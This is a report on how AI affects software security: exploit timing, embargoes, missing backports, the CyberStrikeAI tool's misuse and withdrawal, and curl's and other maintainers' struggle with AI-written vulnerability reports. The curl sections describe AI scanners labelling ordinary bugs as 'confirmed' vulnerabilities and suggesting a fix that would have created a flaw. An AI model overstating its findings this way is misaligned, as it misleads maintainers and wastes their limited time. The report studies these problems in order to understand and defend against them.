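Craig Costello, a computer scientist at Queensland University of Technology, told Information Age that a patch is public the moment it comes out but "only protects you once you've installed it". The people who install it last therefore bear most of the risk, and AI can add to that risk by letting attackers write exploits sooner and for many more flaws. A human expert's time is expensive, so attackers used to spend it mainly on flaws in very common or valuable products. With AI, a flaw in an add-on with a few thousand users may be worth exploiting.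 Faisal (2026), in *Google Says AI Agents Now Turn Patches Into Working Exploits*, notes that an excerpt published by Google shows exploit_agent examining a WordPress add-on, though a widely used one.

A simple calculation shows why this matters most to slow owners. If the software on a server gets r security fixes a month, and its owner takes d months on average to install one, then about r × d fixes are missing at any time. Let p be the share of fixes that attackers turn into working exploits. The number of usable ways in is then roughly

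r × d × p

Suppose r is 10. An owner who takes three days (0.1 months) to install fixes is missing one on average, while an owner who takes six months is missing 60. If attackers write exploits for 5% of fixes, the quick owner has 0.05 usable flaws on average and the slow owner has 3. If AI raises the share to 30%, the figures become 0.3 and 18. The quick owner is still safe most of the time, but the slow owner has 15 more usable flaws than before. These numbers are invented, and the formula assumes that exploits appear as soon as fixes do. It also leaves out who gets hurt. If the slow owner is a hosting company, the flaws are in the websites of customers who had no say in its patching.

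### How quickly do exploits arrive?

"Time to exploit" usually means the number of days from the publication of a flaw to the first attack on it. The number can depend heavily on which attack counts as the first. Riley reports that attackers had already used the two PaperCut flaws as zero-days in late August, so by the strictest definition the time was negative. Researchers, including some at the security company Huntress, used language models to write working exploits within a day of disclosure. The campaign that hit hundreds of organisations began four days after disclosure. A school that installed the fix on the second day would have avoided that campaign, but someone might already have broken in.

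The recent figures measure quite different things:

| Figure | What it measures | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| 8, 11 and 22 zero-days a month | Flaws that Google knows attackers used before a fix was public | Attacks that nobody noticed or reported |
| One day, for PaperCut | Time researchers needed to write an exploit with AI | Flaws for which researchers tried and failed |
| Four days, for PaperCut | Time until one large campaign's first break-in | Earlier attacks on the same flaws |
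| About 24 hours | A realistic time limit for patching internet-facing systems, which Faisal attributes to Google | How many owners can meet it |

Very few owners could meet a 24-hour limit. At the 30-day patching half-life used earlier, almost 98% of systems would still be unpatched after a day.

According to Otto, Google recorded an average of eight zero-days a month in 2025, 11 a month earlier in 2026 and 22 in August 2026. In its review of 2025, Google Threat Intelligence Group defines a zero-day as a flaw that someone "maliciously exploited in the wild" before a patch was public, and warns that it does not see every case. By that definition, the PHP flaws were zero-days if the attempt on 17 October was hostile, even though PHP's developers had known about them for more than two months.

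Chance alone probably doesn't explain August's count. If zero-days turned up independently at an average of 11 a month, a month with 22 or more would occur only about once in 440 months. But they don't turn up independently, because one attacker may use several flaws together, as with PaperCut, and a single investigation can reveal several. One month is also too little to establish a trend, and the count doesn't show whether AI found any of the flaws. It doesn't measure how fast attackers turn fixes into attacks either, because these attacks came before fixes were available.

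The average time to exploit is misleading in another way. Suppose ten flaws become public on the same day, and attackers exploit five of them after 10 days and five after 400 days. The true average is 205 days, but a researcher who checks after 100 days will find only the first five and report an average of 10 days. Figures for the most recent months therefore tend to look very short, even if nothing has changed. A rise in zero-days also pulls the average down, because each one counts as zero or less, although owners may have just as long as before to install the average fix. The average also leaves out flaws that nobody exploits.

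The PaperCut result avoids these problems because it directly demonstrates that AI can help produce a working exploit within a day, but it does not show how often that happens. Google Threat Intelligence Group also found in September that AI was changing which types of vulnerabilities people discover, so the flaws found in 2026 may be easier or harder to exploit than those found in earlier years.

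### Can open-source projects still keep a secret?

Anil Madhavapeddy, a computer scientist at Cambridge, argues that AI weakens the embargoes that open-source projects rely on, according to InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026). AI agents can turn public clues about a flaw into a working exploit, so keeping the details secret protects users less than it used to. Open-source projects give away many clues because they often discuss and change their code in public, as Log4j's maintainers did with their fix. If Chainguard's account of the PHP flaws is right, even a tiny hint may now be enough to build an exploit.

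Long embargoes should suffer most. If outsiders have a fixed chance p of finding the flaw on any given day, the chance that it stays secret for d days is (1 − p)^d. The table applies this to the time that three projects needed between receiving a report and releasing a fix:

| Daily chance of discovery | React2Shell, 4 days | Log4Shell, 16 days | PHP, 71 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 99.6% | 98% | 93% |
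| 1% | 96% | 85% | 49% |
| 5% | 81% | 44% | 3% |

Nobody knows the real daily chance that an embargo fails, and it surely rises when a hint gets out. But if AI raised it from 0.1% to 1%, a four-day embargo would be almost as safe as before, while a ten-week one would fail about half the time. React's embargo fits this, since no one has reported an attack that happened before the fix came out.

Madhavapeddy proposes fixing flaws and releasing the fixes faster. That is right for most flaws, but some are too difficult to fix quickly. One of PHP's October fixes turned out to be incomplete even after ten weeks of work. Faster releases also help only those who install them promptly. For anyone who takes three months to install a fix, an earlier release may only let attackers start sooner.

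Projects can also develop fixes in private, as React and PHP did. This removes most of the clues before the release, but leaves fewer people to check the work. It does not hide the published fix, which is the clue most useful to a system like exploit_agent.

Google, like VulnCheck, judged most of the supposed PHP exploits to be useless, and thought they were probably AI-generated. Their failure is good evidence that difficult flaws are still hard to exploit, even with AI, but weaker evidence about what attackers can do with AI, because people publish broken exploits for attention, often without testing them. An attacker with an automated system can test an exploit, discard it and write another, at little cost beyond the computing.

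So Madhavapeddy is probably right about long embargoes, particularly those that many organisations share. Short ones still seem worth keeping, because they let hosting companies prepare and the alternative is to publish a flaw before anyone has a fix.

### Fixes that users cannot install

Sometimes attackers can read a fix that users can't yet install. In *Finding missing security backports with Roi Nisimi*, Bressers (2026) interviewed a researcher at Orca Security who looks for these cases. Developers usually work on a main copy of the code, which will become a future version. When they fix a flaw there, they also have to copy the fix into the versions people are using now, which is called backporting. If they forget, the latest release stays vulnerable, and attackers can learn about the flaw from the fix in the public code.

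In the cases Nisimi has seen, the developers usually knew they were fixing a security flaw. They forgot to copy the fix because copying is manual work, and when a project has few maintainers, they tend to spend their time on new features. Some projects have tools that copy fixes automatically, but the developers don't use them or the tools don't work properly.

Nisimi says that his scans have produced results "in the thousands", including serious flaws in popular projects. These results come from a company that sells security products, and some may be false alarms or flaws that nobody can exploit. But even a few hundred real flaws would be a problem, because an owner who follows the usual advice and installs every update on the day it comes out would still be exposed. The maintainers have to fix the flaws, and they could run the same kind of scan on their own projects before attackers do.

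### Withdrawing a tool after criminals have copied it

In late September 2026 the Chinese security company ThreatBook bought CyberStrikeAI, a free AI tool for penetration testing. The project's page had a notice limiting its use to systems that users owned or had permission to test, but the security company Kaspersky described a campaign in which attackers used the tool against educational organisations in several African and Latin American countries. After the first break-in, they used it to take control of whole networks.

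About two months after the purchase, ThreatBook withdrew the free version and removed it from GitHub. By then, people had made over 1,300 forks (independent copies) of the project, according to The Hacker News' *ThreatBook Kills Open-Source Version of CyberStrikeAI After Hackers Use It* (2026). Some were still online after the withdrawal. Even if ThreatBook could have deleted 99% of them, about 13 would have remained, and an attacker needs only one. Many people had presumably also downloaded the program to their own computers, where no one else can delete it.

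ThreatBook warned that the remaining copies might not be safe, which could deter some inexperienced criminals. The copies will also become less useful unless someone updates them, but anyone with the code can do that, and attackers have other tools. In November the Italian and Swiss cybersecurity agencies warned of automated attacks with CyberStrikeAI, CAIRN, PentAGI and two similar programs. The Italian agency said such tools let even poorly organised attackers work at a scale that used to require skilled staff.

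The withdrawal probably hurt honest users more than criminals. Companies that tested their own networks with CyberStrikeAI lost their official source of updates and now have to find another tool or trust a stranger's copy, while criminals who already have a working version can keep using it.

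## curl: what AI-written vulnerability reports did to one project

Security researchers have AI tools much like those criminals use, and they send what they find to the maintainers who must fix it. The maintainers of curl, a free tool for transferring data, have published an unusually complete record of the result. In 2025 they lost many hours to reports of flaws that did not exist. At the end of January 2026 they stopped paying for reports. By April most reports were well made, and the total number was higher than ever.

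### Thirty billion copies and seven people

curl fetches a web page or sends a file when somebody types a command. Its library, libcurl, does the same job inside other programs, including PHP. Phones, cars, televisions, printers and medical devices contain it. Daniel Stenberg has led the project since the 1990s. In *30 years of Internet transfers with curl* (2026), Stenberg estimates that there are 30 billion installations. The figure is rough, because most users never tell him they have libcurl, and he has to look for its name in manuals and lists of credits.

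Seven people handle curl's security reports. Stenberg works on curl full time, but in *Death by a thousand slops* (2025) he wrote that some of his colleagues might have only three hours a week for it. The team triages every report, and for each real flaw it writes a fix, works out which versions contain the flaw and publishes an advisory.

In April 2019 curl started a bug bounty on the platform HackerOne, paying people who reported real vulnerabilities. Stenberg's *curl bug-bounty stats* covers the first five and a half years, when the project received 477 reports, about seven a month. Of these, 15% described real vulnerabilities and 19% described ordinary bugs that did not threaten security. The other 65% described neither, but the team could dismiss most of them within minutes.

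### Reports of flaws that did not exist

Stenberg dates the decline to the second half of 2024, and it was slow at first. By April 2025 he had marked only 11 of 520 reports as AI slop, and 12 of the 43 reports since his previous count (28%) had described ordinary bugs. But in May he announced that curl would ask all reporters whether they had used AI and instantly ban anyone who sent slop. In the announcement, which Willison (2025) reproduced, he wrote that the project had not yet seen "a single valid security report done with AI help".

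In early July, curl was receiving about two reports a week. About 20% of that year's reports were AI slop, and only about 5% had turned out to be real vulnerabilities. So most of the bad reports were not obviously written by AI, although Stenberg suspected that AI had misled many of their authors too.

His October 2026 slides, *High volume AI vulnerability reports*, examine one invented report. It described a crash that did not happen and blamed it on a function that curl did not have. It also included made-up output from a debugger, a tool for looking inside a running program. These details made it look as though the reporter had already done the hard part of the work.

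Proving that a report is invented takes work. A maintainer can quickly find that the function it names is missing, but the reporter might have given the wrong name for a real one, so somebody still has to try to reproduce the crash. Stenberg wrote in 2025 that each report occupied three or four people for half an hour to three hours each. One invented report could use up 1.5 to 12 hours of work. Eight reports arrived in one week that July, which would have taken 12 to 96 hours at the same rates.

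As the share of reports that described real vulnerabilities fell, the curl team had to read more reports to find each one. It read between six and seven reports per vulnerability when the share was 15%, and 20 when it was 5%.

Yet AI tools were already finding real flaws in curl. In October 2025 the maintainers finished going through 809 possible problems that two companies, ZeroPath and Aisle, had found with such tools. About 15% were real, according to Stenberg's weekly email of 17 October, which led to roughly 120 fixes. By mid-December, according to another of his emails, AI tools had found all three vulnerabilities awaiting publication. ZeroPath's and Aisle's lists were no more accurate than an ordinary batch of reports before 2025, but skilled people were responsible for them and kept working with the maintainers afterwards.

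### The end of the bounty

curl ended its bounty on 31 January 2026, after 87 confirmed vulnerabilities and over $100,000 in rewards. In *The end of the curl bug-bounty* (2026), Stenberg explained that he wanted to remove the incentive to send made-up reports. He had considered charging a fee for each report but decided against it, partly because a fee would also keep out some people with real findings. CIS described this as the closure of a reporting programme, but curl kept accepting reports and only stopped paying for them.

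Money can't be the whole reason for the slop. HackerOne compared curl with other open-source projects that paid bounties, including Ruby, Node and Rails. The other projects' report volumes stayed flat or fell slightly over a year in which curl's rose sharply. Stenberg thinks money mattered a great deal, but he doesn't know why curl suffered more than the others.

The project also moved its reporting to GitHub, and only eight reports arrived in February, one of them a real vulnerability, according to Stenberg's email of 27 February. It is unclear how much of the drop came from ending the bounty, because some reporters may not have found the new address yet.

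GitHub worked poorly for the team. In *curl security moves again* (2026), Stenberg complained that GitHub sent the full text of private reports by ordinary email, where the details could leak. Maintainers could not publish rejected reports, label reports as slop or write notes hidden from the reporter. On 1 March they went back to HackerOne, still without a bounty, and new reports began to arrive at once.

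### A flood of mostly accurate reports

These reports were much better. In April, Stenberg (*High-Quality Chaos*, 2026) declared the slop problem over, although almost every report now involved AI. When asked what the project had done to improve matters, Stenberg (2026) replied, "we changed nothing, the tooling changed".

That is a little too modest, since ending the bounty may have put off some people who had been guessing for money. But maintainers of 27 other projects told him in an informal poll that they saw the same trend, so better tools were probably the main cause.

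| Period | Hours between reports | AI slop | Confirmed vulnerabilities | Ordinary bugs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2019 to late 2024 | about 100 | under 3% | 15% | 19% |
| January to early July 2025 | about 84 | about 20% | about 5% | 28% up to April |
| February 2026, on GitHub | about 84 | some | 1 in 8 | – |
| From March 2026 | 20 in April | almost none | 15–16% in April | about 43% |

The figure of one report every 20 hours comes from Stenberg's email of 18 April 2026. That is about 36 reports a month, five times the rate before 2025. The 43% is his average for 2026 up to November. The share of reports confirmed as vulnerabilities only returned to its old level, but well over half of all reports now described a real problem of some kind, compared with about a third before 2025.

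The pace had some precedent. Stenberg's emails for two weeks in December 2025 mention 15 reports, or one every 22 hours. One report was 736 lines long, according to his email of 27 December. In the spring, however, the team could no longer treat most reports as rubbish.

By November 2026 curl had confirmed 81 vulnerabilities that year, nearly as many as in almost seven years of the bounty. Its June release fixed a record 18, including one that had been in the code since March 2001, as SecurityWeek's *25-Year-Old Vulnerability Patched in Curl* reported. None of the 18 was rated above medium severity. The release had fewer new features than Stenberg wanted because the reports took so much time. In *The pressure* (May 2026), Stenberg wrote that he was spending almost all his days on the reports and that his wife had voiced concern about his working hours for the first time.

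### What one real flaw required

On 15 September 2026, Luna Tong of Anthropic reported a flaw in curl found with OSS-Scanner, the company's service for checking open-source code. In rare circumstances, a malicious server could use the flaw to run its own code on a computer that connected to it. The report included a complete test setup, and curl's security team confirmed the flaw within hours.

So the team needed about as long to start believing a true report as it might have needed to reject a false one. The maintainers then had to fix the flaw, add tests and look for similar mistakes. They judged that a successful attack would be extremely difficult, so they rated the flaw high instead of critical. They brought the next release forward by two weeks and warned Linux distributions and paying customers in advance. In early October, Stenberg announced the release date in *Twenty-two pending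 curl vulnerabilities* (2026) but kept the details secret.

The fix came out on 14 October, 29 days after the report, along with fixes for 21 less serious vulnerabilities. The team could have released the fix sooner, but it did not want to introduce mistakes by hurrying, and the extra time let it include the other fixes.

### Why better reports can take longer to judge

A proper test is enough to disprove an invented crash. When the reported behavior is real, the team has to answer harder questions, such as whether an attacker could cause it, whether any program uses curl in that way, and whether the manual already warns about it. In his slides, Stenberg estimates that this work takes hours to days per issue and notes that the fix is usually quick once the team has confirmed the problem.

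Assessing these reports takes a lot of judgement. In May, a scan with Anthropic's Mythos model listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities in curl. After several hours, the team accepted one, which it rated low severity. Three of the others were shortcomings that curl's documentation already described, and one was an ordinary bug.

In November a single email from OSS-Scanner announced 45 vulnerabilities. Stenberg submitted them to the project's public list over several days to soften the blow. According to *curl on OSS-Scanner*, the maintainers reached these verdicts:

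| Verdict | Findings |
|---|---|
| Vulnerability, low severity | 5 |
| Ordinary bug | 36 |
| Not a bug | 3 |
| Completely wrong | 1 |

The completely wrong finding recommended a change that would have created the vulnerability it warned about, so a busy maintainer who trusted the report could have made curl less safe. Still, 41 of the 45 findings described something worth fixing, which is a very good result for a bug-finding tool but a much worse one for a tool that labelled all 45 as vulnerabilities.

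Some findings came with a suggested fix, and a few of those fixes were almost exactly right. More often a person had to read the long report, work out what was wrong and write the fix. Eleven of the bugs were still open when Stenberg wrote about them. A researcher can now get a report and a working demonstration from a prompt or two, but the fix has to work on more than 110 operating systems without breaking existing programs. If the reporter doesn't write the fix, the maintainers have to write it and then find someone to review it.

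Duplicates add to the work because many people run similar tools on the same public code. Suppose ten researchers scan curl independently, each has a chance p of finding a particular flaw, and all of them report what they find. For every flaw that at least one of them finds, the average number of reports is

10p ÷ (1 − (1 − p)^10)

This is about 1.2 reports per flaw when p is 5% and about 3.1 when p is 30%. Better tools find more flaws but also produce more duplicate reports of each one, and a maintainer has to read every duplicate closely enough to recognize the known problem. Researchers also feed each new curl fix to AI models to look for similar mistakes, much as exploit_agent did for attacks, so one fix can lead to several more reports.

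### A month without reports

In July 2026 curl accepted no vulnerability reports. Stenberg (2026) wrote in *curl summer of bliss* that the team would read about any emergencies in August, or earlier for anyone with a support contract. The maintainers rested, reviewed old proposals and worked on features again. Stenberg later said the pause was possibly the project's best decision in a long while.

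Stenberg had feared an avalanche of reports after the July pause, but only seven came in the first week, one of them a real vulnerability, according to his email of 8 August. In May, curl had been getting more than one report a day, so July would normally have brought at least 30. Many of the would-be reporters seem to have lost interest, or perhaps waited longer. If 15% of those reports had been correct, four or five vulnerabilities went unreported for a while. Stenberg said he would be surprised if attackers had gained from the pause, though he admitted that nobody knew yet.

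No company bought a support contract because of it. Stenberg concluded that commercial users weren't worried, but some may not have known that they depended on curl, much as many organisations did not know they had Log4j. Support contracts also don't help someone who owns a television that contains libcurl.

Around the same time, a large US power company asked the project to update a libcurl file that a scanner had found on its Windows computers. The maintainers couldn't, because some other program had installed the file and only that program's maker could replace it safely.

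### Why curl did not turn AI away

Stenberg refused to ignore reports that involved AI, as some people had told him to, because a vulnerability is just as dangerous to curl's users however it was found. AI tools had led to 200 to 300 fixes in the eight to ten months before May 2026. By October, Aisle had found 35 published vulnerabilities, more than any other group or person in curl's history.

The project also has AI tools review proposed changes to its code. They often find a problem or two that the human reviewers missed, though they are sometimes wrong, and people make the final decision on every change. This is much easier on the maintainers than a stranger's report, because it catches mistakes before they reach users, so the maintainers don't have to write an advisory or warn anyone.

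Since 26 October 2026, curl has asked people to report flaws of low or medium severity in public. Stenberg hopes that outsiders will help assess them and check the fixes. He accepts that attackers will also have slightly longer to exploit these flaws. This mainly harms people who update promptly, since anyone with a two-year-old copy would remain exposed anyway. The trade seems reasonable for minor flaws if outsiders do help.

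### How far curl's experience applies elsewhere

curl publishes rejected reports as well as accepted ones, so others can check Stenberg's account. His percentages still depend on the team's judgement. In autumn 2026 the maintainers began to reject more unlikely problems that they might once have rated as low-severity vulnerabilities. A fall in the confirmed share after that could come from stricter rules and not from worse reports.

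Maintainers have tested and improved curl's code for almost 30 years, which probably explains why AI tools found so few serious flaws in it. The same tools could find far worse flaws in a neglected project. HackerOne's comparison suggests that curl also received more slop than most projects, so its 2025 figures probably overstate what an average project received. But an average project doesn't have a full-time leader, six experienced colleagues and paying customers, and would struggle with far fewer reports. Several other projects copied curl's summer break. The risk of a break depends on how serious a project's undiscovered flaws are, and projects tested less than curl have less reason to assume theirs are minor.

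## How much reporting can open-source projects absorb?

Most projects have far less time for reports than curl does. In Axios' *AI agents spam the volunteers securing open-source software* (2026), Christopher Robinson, the OpenSSF's chief technology officer, estimated that a popular open-source project would normally get two or three bug reports a week, and a less popular one about one a month. By March 2026, some projects were getting hundreds at once. Robinson suggested a report might take a maintainer two to eight hours. A batch of 200 would then take 400 to 1,600 hours, or 10 to 40 weeks of full-time work for one person.

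### How a backlog grows

Let a be the number of reports that arrive each week and c the number that the maintainers can handle. Whenever a exceeds c, the backlog grows every week by

a − c

Suppose a project receives ten reports a week, each takes four hours to handle, and its volunteers have ten hours a week between them. The volunteers can handle 2.5 reports a week, so the backlog grows by 7.5 a week and reaches 390 after a year. If they take reports in order, one that arrives then will wait three years.

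Before AI, the same volunteers would just about have kept up, because 2.5 reports a week is in the middle of Robinson's range for a popular project. The table compares three ways to help them:

| Change | Reports a week | Hours per report | Hours available | Handled | Change in backlog |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 4 | 10 | 2.5 | +7.5 |
| A filter removes four bad reports | 6 | 4 | 10 | 2.5 | +3.5 |
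| Twice the staff time | 10 | 4 | 20 | 5 | +5 |
| A tested fix comes with each report | 10 | 3 | 10 | 3.3 | +6.7 |
| All three | 6 | 3 | 20 | 6.7 | −0.7 |

The filter helps the most here because five of the ten reports are assumed to be worthless and it catches four of them. HackerOne says in Help Net Security's *AI is drowning software maintainers in junk security reports* (2026) that it offers this kind of early filtering. But a filter helps less as reports improve. If nine of the ten reports were real, even a perfect filter would remove only one. curl has been in roughly this position since March 2026. A filter can also discard a real report by mistake, leaving the flaw unfixed.

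In the table, a supplied fix saves only one hour because, in Stenberg's experience, confirming a problem usually takes longer than repairing it. A supplied fix would save far more time on a repair as difficult as PHP's.

Even if the project made all three changes and the filter also removed 40% of the old backlog, clearing the remaining 234 reports at 0.7 a week would take nearly seven years.

A team can have a long queue even when the number of reports it can handle each week (c) is slightly larger than the number that arrive (a), because reports arrive in bursts and some take much longer than others. In a standard model with random arrivals and handling times, the average number of unfinished reports is a ÷ (c − a). If a team can handle ten reports a week, it has four unfinished on average when eight arrive each week, and 19 when 9.5 arrive. So a project that copes well one month may be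 badly behind a few months later after a small increase in reports.

### What maintainers say

The Linux Foundation, a non-profit that supports many large open-source projects, published a survey in October 2026. According to *New LF Research Survey Shows Generative AI Cuts Open Source Coding Time*, 59% of maintainers had seen contributions grow since the rise of generative AI. They estimated that 25% of incoming pull requests, which are proposed changes to a project's code, were AI slop. In large projects, the figures were 69% and 31%.

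Large projects seem to suffer more than small ones, even though they have more people to share the work. Carter reports in *Navigating Open Source Software Development in the Generative AI Era* that 64% of maintainers at large projects said AI-assisted contributions had lengthened reviews. In projects with more than 50 contributors, burnout had replaced code quality as the main worry.

These figures are rough. *AI slop is piling up highest on the biggest open-source projects* (Zorz, 2026) reports a sample of 234 contributors and maintainers, only some of them from large projects. If 50 people answered the question about longer reviews, the margin of error on the 64% would be about 13 percentage points either way. The Linux Foundation openly invited people to take its *Survey on Generative AI and Open Source Software Development* and offered a discount on training courses. Maintainers who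 were angry about slop may have been more eager to answer, and the most overworked may not have had 20 minutes to spare.

It is also unclear what people counted as slop. Carter describes the 25% as low-quality, AI-generated submissions, but Zorz describes the figure for large projects as changes that are "low quality or AI-generated". By Zorz's description, a good change written with AI would count. The survey also concerns proposed code changes, which a maintainer can close without much risk, while ignoring a vulnerability report is more dangerous.

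*An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests* (Vanderose, 2026) examined pull requests that maintainers had labelled as slop. The number of these rose in mid-2025 and peaked in May 2026. Maintainers typically closed them within three days, mostly without giving a reason, so many of them probably took little work to handle. The number fell after May, which may mean that submissions improved or that maintainers stopped bothering to label slop.

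The Linux Foundation recruited 308 people through another open call for a second survey, which covered security work in both companies and open-source projects. OpenSSF's *The AI Security Gap Hiding in Software Maintenance* (2026) reports that 83% were concerned about the extra maintenance from a high volume of updates, 44% felt prepared for it and 43% were already dealing with it. AI coding tools had increased the number of external dependencies in their software, according to 60%, which gave them more components to update. The article's author, Abby Kearns, runs ActiveState, which sponsored the research and sells vetted open-source components. The 43% already dealing with the extra maintenance are a better guide to the size of the problem than the 83% who were concerned, since people can easily be concerned about a problem they don't have.

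Six authors writing for the Association for Computing Machinery, a society for computer scientists, reached a similar conclusion through argument rather than a survey. *AI is adding to the review load on open-source projects* (Zorz, 2026) summarises their argument that AI makes code easy to write and submit, but a person still has to judge it, and many projects have no reliable income to pay that person. The Apache Software Foundation, which supports Log4j, brought in about $2.4 million in 2024, less than 1% of the Linux Foundation's $292 million. Numbers for open source as a whole are hard to collect because every project governs itself.

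### What happened to 120,918 bug reports

The best direct evidence comes from *Copilot or Culprit?* (Liu, Lyu and colleagues, 2026). The researchers collected 120,918 public bug reports opened between January 2024 and September 2026 in 101 popular projects. They classified the reports with a language model, checked the results with a second model and settled disagreements by hand.

AI use was visible in 0.7% of reports in 2024 and 11.1% in September 2026. The total number of reports stayed fairly steady, so these projects did not see a surge like curl's. This may be partly because researchers usually report vulnerabilities privately, and the data exclude private reports. The sample also excluded projects with very few or very many reports, and AI use was counted only where someone had mentioned or suspected it.

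Liu and colleagues compared two kinds of bug report with other reports from the same project and quarter. In AI-assisted reports, a person had run into the bug and used AI to help describe it. In the other kind, AI had found the bug itself. In their first 30 days, AI-assisted reports received an average of 0.46 more maintainer actions, such as running a test or asking for information, a sizeable increase over the two that ordinary reports received. The AI-assisted reports were more complete, but maintainers still had to separate what the person had seen from what the AI had guessed.

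The number of actions fell by 0.93 for bugs that AI had found, and fewer than 20% of these reports received any reply. So real maintainers don't behave like the volunteers in the calculation, who eventually read everything. They probably leave some reports unanswered when they are short of time.

Of the 160 AI-discovered reports that projects closed within 90 days, 96 had no clear verdict, and 71 of those had no comments. Liu and colleagues think many were ignored. That is likely, but a maintainer can also fix a bug and close the report without commenting.

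Maintainers respond better to careful reports. Liu and colleagues submitted 53 AI-discovered bugs of their own, after rerunning every test and having a colleague check the result. Maintainers confirmed 37 and rejected two. The other 14 were still undecided, so even careful reporters may wait a long time for an answer. The study counts actions, not hours, so it doesn't measure how much time AI reports take overall.

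### The Linux kernel

AI-generated security reports have strained even a project as large as the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system. In LWN's *Quote of the week* (2025), kernel maintainer Greg Kroah-Hartman counted about one AI-hallucinated security report a week, which he called "not bad overall". By May 2026, AI reports had made the kernel's security list "almost entirely unmanageable", Linux creator Linus Torvalds wrote, according to Slashdot's *Linus Torvalds*. He blamed "enormous duplication" from different people finding the same bugs with the same tools. Security staff spent their time forwarding reports or explaining that somebody had already fixed the bug.

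Kernel developers nevertheless went from fixing about 500 CVEs per release to nearly 2,000, according to TechSpot (2026). A release comes out every nine or ten weeks, so the higher figure is about 30 a day. Slashdot's *The Linux Kernel Is Approaching 2,000 CVEs Per Release* (2026) notes that most of these CVEs are low-priority flaws, often in old code for obscure hardware. The kernel team also gives a CVE number to almost any fix that might matter for security.

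Companies pay many of the kernel's developers to work on it, so its record is a poor guide to how a library with two volunteers would cope. But it suggests that in a large project, the few people who sort reports may run out of time before the many developers who write fixes do.

### Can AI do some of the reading?

Three in four maintainers in the Linux Foundation's October survey used AI to help check submissions, usually to summarise a change or look for mistakes in its logic. People who used AI said it cut their review time by more than 40%. If that is right, a team could review about 67% more submissions in the same time. However, about one in five developers said AI slowed them down on the most complex tasks.

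These are people's estimates of their own speed, and it is hard to judge how long a job would have taken without AI. Also, 64% of maintainers at large projects said reviews had become longer, which seems to conflict with these estimates. Both could be true if AI speeds up ordinary reviews but brings in more submissions that look fine and turn out to need careful work.

The Linux Foundation's *State of AI Impact on Software Security and Cybersecurity 2026* found that false alarms from scanning tools increased workloads by 30%, while AI coding tools sped up security development by 17%.

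In the projects that Liu and colleagues studied, the share of maintainers' replies that openly involved AI rose from 0.07% in 2024 to 6.88% in August 2026. Most of these replies investigated code or recommended fixes. Five projects accounted for nearly two-thirds of the AI-involved replies in 2026, so most maintainers had yet to benefit much. The study did not measure whether projects that used AI finished handling reports sooner.

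BestHub's *Linux Kernel Maintainers Overwhelmed by AI‑Generated Reports, 5‑10 Daily* reports that two-thirds of the AI-written patches kernel developers have tried "apply cleanly", which means only that they fit the current code. A person still has to check whether they fix the flaw without breaking something else.

AI therefore seems to reduce some of the work, as curl's maintainers also found when they used it to review their own changes. Whether it saves more time than it takes up is unknown and probably varies a lot between projects.

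### More fixes for everyone else to install

When maintainers keep up with reports, the people who use their software have more fixes to install. Microsoft's products are mostly not open source, but its monthly security releases show the scale. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft Shatters Patch Tuesday Record With 974 CVE Fixes in September 2026* (2026), Microsoft fixed 120 flaws in May, 570 in July and 974 in September. On 13 October it fixed over 1,400, more than in all of 2020, the previous record year, according to Krebs's *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws* (2026). Krebs also reports that Microsoft credits language models for the high number of discoveries.

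Published counts of the vulnerabilities Microsoft fixed in October range from 1,411 in *Microsoft Fixes 1411 Security Vulnerabilities And 3 Zero-Day Vulnerabilities* (Nair, 2026) to 1,415 in *Patch Tuesday Fixes 1,415 Vulnerabilities* (gHale, 2026). Counting rules made a much bigger difference in July, when Zero Day Initiative's *The July 2026 Security Update Review* (2026) counted 621 new Microsoft flaws and Infosecurity Magazine counted 570. Microsoft also listed about 480 flaws in its Edge browser and in Chromium, the open-source browser code that Edge uses. Including them brings the total to about 1,100.

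Some of the 621 were in online services, where Microsoft installs the fix and customers have nothing to do. *Microsoft just broke its October Patch Tuesday record again* (Huculak, 2026) reports that 1,102 of October's fixes were for Windows, but Microsoft bundles its Windows fixes, so PC owners didn't have to install each one separately. The number of fixes is therefore much larger than the number of updates customers have to install.

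But a bigger bundle is more likely to break something. If each fix has a 0.01% chance of disrupting a company's systems, a bundle of 100 fixes would disrupt them about 1% of the time, and a bundle of 1,102 about 10% of the time. The real chances are unknown, and no PC uses every part of Windows that was repaired. Still, fear of breaking something was the most common reason for postponing fixes in the Linux Foundation's security survey, at 28%, ahead of lack of time at 22%. Companies may therefore take longer to test large bundles, which would delay every fix in them.

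Linux users have a similar problem. Slashdot's *Linux Kernel Team Publishes 432 CVEs In Two Days* points out that administrators have to work out which flaws affect their systems and which kernel updates they need. Before they can install those updates, each Linux distribution must copy the relevant fixes into the older kernels it supports. The organisations that catalogue flaws also have more work. The US National Vulnerability Database, which adds severity scores and lists of affected products to CVE records, already had a large backlog in 2024.

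### Does a longer queue cause more break-ins?

People who worry about overloaded maintainers usually assume that a longer queue of reports delays important fixes, and that attackers use the delay to break in. No published study seems to have followed a group of projects over time to see whether longer queues lead to more break-ins, and the evidence for each step is indirect.

A longer queue does not have to delay the most important fixes, because maintainers can deal with serious reports first. If the volunteers with ten hours a week spend 15 minutes on a first look at each of their ten reports, they have 7.5 hours left, enough to handle nearly two reports fully. If only one in ten is serious, they can fix every serious flaw promptly even while the backlog of minor ones grows.

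This works only if 15 minutes is enough to recognise a serious report, and curl's experience suggests it often isn't. curl still fixed its most serious flaw of 2026 within a month, but it has an unusually capable team. Reading useless reports probably slowed PHP's security team in repairing the October flaws, although the repair would likely have taken weeks anyway.

Liu and colleagues found that projects were about three percentage points less likely to close an AI-assisted report within 90 days than a comparable ordinary report. The difference is small, and it doesn't show whether AI-assisted reports delayed other repairs.

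Delay harms users only if an attacker finds the same flaw before users install the fix. The kernel's new documentation warns that several researchers often report the same AI-found bug to the security team on the same day. If honest researchers with similar tools keep finding the same flaws, attackers probably can too, so each week of delay is more dangerous than it used to be.

Attackers may never use most of the new flaws. When Microsoft released its October fixes, only one of the flaws they covered was known to have been used in an attack, though attackers may use more of them now that the fixes are public. Satnam Narang of the security company Tenable told CyberScoop (2026) that AI was "creating larger haystacks, but it isn't finding more needles". Tenable sells tools for deciding which flaws to fix first, so this view suits its business, but kernel and curl maintainers also say that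 most findings are of low severity.

Overload can also harm bystanders even when it doesn't delay fixes. The attacker in the xz-utils case gained control of the project partly because its maintainer was exhausted and needed help. A maintainer with hundreds of unread reports has even more reason to accept help from a stranger.

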